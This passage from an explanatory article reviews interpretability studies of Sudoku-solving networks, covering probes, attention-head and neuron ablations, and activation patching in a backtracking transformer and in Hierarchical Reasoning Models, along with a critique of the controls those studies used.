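| Tokens per filled cell | Three | One |
| Solver's methods | Singles and five elimination strategies | Singles, then guessing and backtracking |
| Training puzzles | 1.8 million, none needing a guess | 2.7 million from the wider collection |
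| Puzzle accuracy | 87.18% | 97.5% |
| Source of the candidates | Logits for one chosen cell | Trained probes for all cells at once |

The training method mostly follows Giannoulis and colleagues, but it uses the ordinary next-token loss instead of their loss, which allowed for several valid next moves. The solver fills the available singles of each kind in random order and, when it has to guess, picks one of the cells with the fewest candidates.

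The change to one token per move could matter a great deal, because the network has to score all 729 combinations of cell and digit at a single position. Training should therefore strongly favor gathering candidate information about the whole board in one place. The original network predicts a row, then a column, then a digit, so it could spread this work over three positions. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not test networks trained on text without backtracking, so it is unknown whether the original network represents the board in the same way.

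### What the probes recovered

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on another 1,280. The probes took their input from the token that marks the end of the clues, after each of the eight layers.

| What the probes had to determine | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 80% |
| Is digit d a candidate in this cell? | 729 | 100% (layers 4 to 6) |
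| Is digit d already in this unit? | 243 | 100% (from the middle layers on) |

For the candidates, an answer counted as correct only if the probes were right about all nine digits in the cell.

The unit facts are enough to give the candidate sets. For a digit d and an empty cell, let p_row be 1 if d already appears in the cell's row and 0 if it doesn't, and define p_column and p_box in the same way. Then d is a candidate exactly when

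p_row + p_column + p_box = 0

In our example cell, all three values are 0 for the 7, so 7 is a simple candidate. For the 4, p_row is 1, so 4 is not. A linear probe can apply this rule because it computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. If the activations hold the unit facts at a roughly constant strength, the candidate probes need no further information.

The same facts aren't enough to tell which digit is in which cell. A cell that holds a 7 has three values of 1 for that digit, but so does any empty cell with a 7 elsewhere in its row, column and box, which fits the weaker result for the digits themselves. (Kniazev and Fijalkow's explanation has "absent" in one place where they must mean "present".) The network may not need a copy of every digit at this position, since its attention heads can go back to the clues.

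The directions of the candidate probes are further evidence that the network stores facts about units. Suppose that, for a given digit, each of the 27 units has its own direction of length 1, and that these directions are all orthogonal. If a cell's candidate direction is the sum of the directions for its three units (up to sign), its length is √3. The dot product of two cells' directions then equals the number of units they share, k, and the cosine of the angle between them is

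k / (√3 × √3) = k/3

The measured averages at layer 6 are very close to this:

| Relation between the two cells | Predicted cosine | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same row and box | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| Same column and box | 0.667 | 0.657 |
| Same row only | 0.333 | 0.339 |
| Same column only | 0.333 | 0.326 |
| Same box only | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| No shared unit | 0 | −0.016 to 0.057 |

Nine digits need 243 such directions, which fit easily into a space of 576 dimensions. If the network kept 81 unrelated candidate sets, we would expect cosines near zero. Cells in the same row tend to share candidates, which could make their probes more similar during training, but it is hard to see why this would produce cosines of almost exactly one third and two thirds. The fit is looser in some other layers, such as layer 3, where the cosine for cells that share a row and a box is 0.89.

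The unit representation seems to form at layer 4. Unit probes trained on any of layers 4 to 7 work almost perfectly on the other three, while probes from layers 1 to 3 fail on later layers.

It also lasts as the grid fills up. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the same probes later in the solution, the share of exact matches fell towards zero. They attribute this to the probes' thresholds, which they had set on boards with few digits. In layers 4 to 7, the chance that a probe scored a case where the digit is present higher than one where it is absent stayed at about 1.0. This measure does not depend on the threshold.

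That is much better evidence of a running record than the logit readout provides. A harder test would be to check positions just after a failed guess, where the abandoned digits are still in the text but no longer on the board. Kniazev and Fijalkow report averages by the number of empty cells and don't report those positions separately.

### From excluded digits to the next move

Several attention heads in the middle layers draw mainly on one unit or on three neighbouring units. Kniazev and Fijalkow calculated what each head adds directly to the logits. A head that covers a column lowers the scores for placing a digit anywhere in that column if the digit is already there, and raises them if it is missing.

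To check this, they ablated three heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average over many puzzles. This raised the logits of illegal moves in the units the head covers, by 1.43 for a head covering columns 4 to 6, 1.69 for one covering rows 7 to 9, and 0.94 for one covering the central box. These increases make an illegal move about 2.6 to 5.4 times as likely relative to a move whose logit stays the same. In similar units that the head does not cover, the logits of illegal moves fell slightly. The heads therefore enforce the rules locally, although they did not explain how each head comes to attend to the right positions.

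In 98.77% of naked singles, the correct digit already scores higher than the other eight before the final MLP. The network still has to select which cell to fill, and a small group of neurons in the final MLP plays a large part in that selection.

Kniazev and Fijalkow searched the final MLP for neurons whose average activation is much higher when one particular cell has exactly one candidate left. They found 91, with one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other 10. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount and has almost no effect on other cells. The right digit already has the highest score in the cell, so the neuron doesn't have to single it out. If new digits in the grid ruled out the 5 and the 7 in our cell, its neuron would raise all nine scores there, and the 2 would still have the highest score.

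They took 1,000 boards with two naked singles and suppressed the neuron or neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill. The other naked single on each board served as a good control. The logit of the correct move fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other naked single rose by 0.66. The neurons therefore affect the choice of one specific cell.

This circuit covers only naked singles. A hidden single can have several candidates, so these neurons would not pick it out. Kniazev and Fijalkow also did not trace what makes the network guess, or how it detects that a branch has failed. The network backtracks in its output text, but nobody has yet explained the computation behind those steps.

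### Does the network use the probe directions?

The ablations test heads and neurons, not the directions that the unit probes found. For those, Kniazev and Fijalkow used activation patching. They took 300 boards at the end of the clues, together with the next step, in which a digit d goes into some cell. Then they changed the earlier activations so that they matched the later ones along the three probe directions for d in that cell's row, column and box:

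x′ = x₁ + Σ (w · x₂ − w · x₁) w

Here x₁ is the vector at the end of the clues, x₂ is the vector one step later, and w is a probe direction scaled to length 1. If the network uses these directions, it should now treat d as already placed and avoid the move.

The network did avoid the move, with a different top choice in about 99% of cases at most layers. The original move's logit averaged 16.8 before the change and fell by as much as 24.8 in the middle layers.

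However, the logit already fell by 14.0 at the earliest layer, before the probes work well. This may be because x₂ comes from the token that places d in the cell, and in the early layers the vector probably still consists largely of that token. The patch may then indicate that this move has just been made, and the network could avoid repeating it without using any facts about units. Checking the other cells in the row would help separate the explanations, because the scores for a 7 should fall in all of them if the patch makes the network treat the row as already containing a 7. Kniazev and Fijalkow report only the original move's logit and the new top choice.

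They also checked whether the new top choice was a legal move on the original board, which would suggest that the patched activations still made sense. It was legal in 73% of cases at the layer with the largest effect, but also in 72% at the earliest layer, so this check doesn't settle the matter either.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also report no control direction for the patching experiment. An equally large change in a random direction, or in the directions for a different digit, would show how much of the effect is specific to the facts that the probes decode. They acknowledge that their causal evidence for the directions comes from a single method. The head and neuron ablations are more convincing because they have controls.

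Even if the network uses the directions exactly as proposed, they would give {2, 5, 7} for our cell, not the solver's {2, 5}. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not probe for eliminations like the one that removes the 7, and their solver never makes them.

### Networks that revise a whole draft

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter design from 2025, instead keeps vectors for all 81 cells and passes them repeatedly through the same layers. It updates some of these vectors, the "low-level" state, more often than the rest, the "high-level" state. After each of up to 16 rounds, it can output a digit for every cell, and later rounds can replace any of those digits.

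Transformers solve far more hard puzzles when they reuse their layers. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) compared several designs of about the same size. An ordinary eight-layer transformer that had to fill the whole grid in one pass solved at most 0.4% of the test puzzles, while one that ran its layers repeatedly solved 51.4%.

HRM's error falls smoothly from round to round when averaged over many puzzles. But Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that on single puzzles, the error often stays flat for many rounds and then suddenly drops to zero. In other cases, the state settles on a wrong answer and stays there. Ren and Liu call this "guessing", but it differs from the guessing used in backtracking search.

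*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar jump in the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller relative of HRM. Running the model for 512 rounds instead of the usual 16 raised the share of hard puzzles it solved from 59.2% to 87.5%. For 99.3% of the puzzles it solved late, the high-level state changed more in the round that produced the solution than in any earlier round.

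Ren and Liu found that HRM can also fail on a puzzle with only one empty cell. That cell is a naked single, which any solver that keeps track of candidates would fill immediately. The failures disappeared after they added easier puzzles to the training data, so the cause seems to be the training rather than the design. They also gave HRM copies of each puzzle with the digits renamed and took a majority vote of its answers, which raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Elimination by the rules works the same way whatever the digits are called, so this gain suggests that HRM doesn't apply the rules uniformly.

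The way changes spread from one cell shows some sign of the grid's structure. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) disturbed the high-level vector of one cell and found that 37% of the resulting change stayed in its 3×3 box, compared with 11% if it had spread evenly. But the 37% includes the disturbed cell itself, and they did not measure this for rows or columns.

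### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe shows that a fact is *decodable*, not that the network uses it. Rodrigues and Kang tested both in HRM. Their probes on the high-level state gave these accuracies:

| Fact about a cell | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit it holds in the current draft | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Whether that digit is correct | 71.3% | 82.5% |
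| Whether the digit is repeated in its row | 74.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether it is repeated in its column | 74.1% | 87.8% |
| Whether it is repeated in its box | 74.0% | 87.5% |

None of these facts is a candidate set. The last three concern conflicts between digits already in HRM's draft. The 88% figure is also hard to judge, because Rodrigues and Kang don't report how often a probe would be right if it always gave the more common answer. Conflicts presumably become rarer as the drafts improve, so that strategy would be right more often in later rounds, which could explain part of the rise.

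The directions for row, column and box conflicts are nearly the same, with cosine similarities of about 0.95, so the probes seem to detect a general signal that something is wrong with the cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network, by contrast, has a separate direction for each unit.

Rodrigues and Kang then removed each probe direction from HRM's state:

z′ = z − (z · w) w

This removes only the component of the vector z along w. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing the probe directions had little effect on HRM's answers, about as much as removing random ones. The state as a whole matters, though. Setting the high-level state to zero in every round reduced cell accuracy by 19.3 percentage points, and replacing it in the last round with the state from another puzzle reduced it by 66.7 points.

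They also looked for other meaningful features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Removing the 50 most active features lowered cell accuracy by about 3.6 points, compared with about 3.4 for 50 random ones. No feature was clearly specialised for any of the facts they tested, including naked and hidden singles. With this method, they found nothing in HRM like the 91 naked-single neurons.

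Despite these results, HRM probably does use the rules, since it could hardly solve such hard puzzles without them. It may hold the same information in several directions, so that removing one leaves enough behind. When Rodrigues and Kang trained probes for the same fact several times, the directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71. Removing one would leave about half of another's squared length (1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.50). HRM might also restore the missing information in its next update.

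The two patterns of results are compatible, partly because the interventions differ. Rodrigues and Kang erased information, while Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced it with false information. A network might still work without the information that a row lacks a 7, yet go wrong if its activations indicate that the row already has one. But the HRM result shows why the missing control matters, because a direction can predict a fact well and still affect the output no more than a random one. Kniazev and Fijalkow have released a trained copy of their network, so other researchers could run that control on it.
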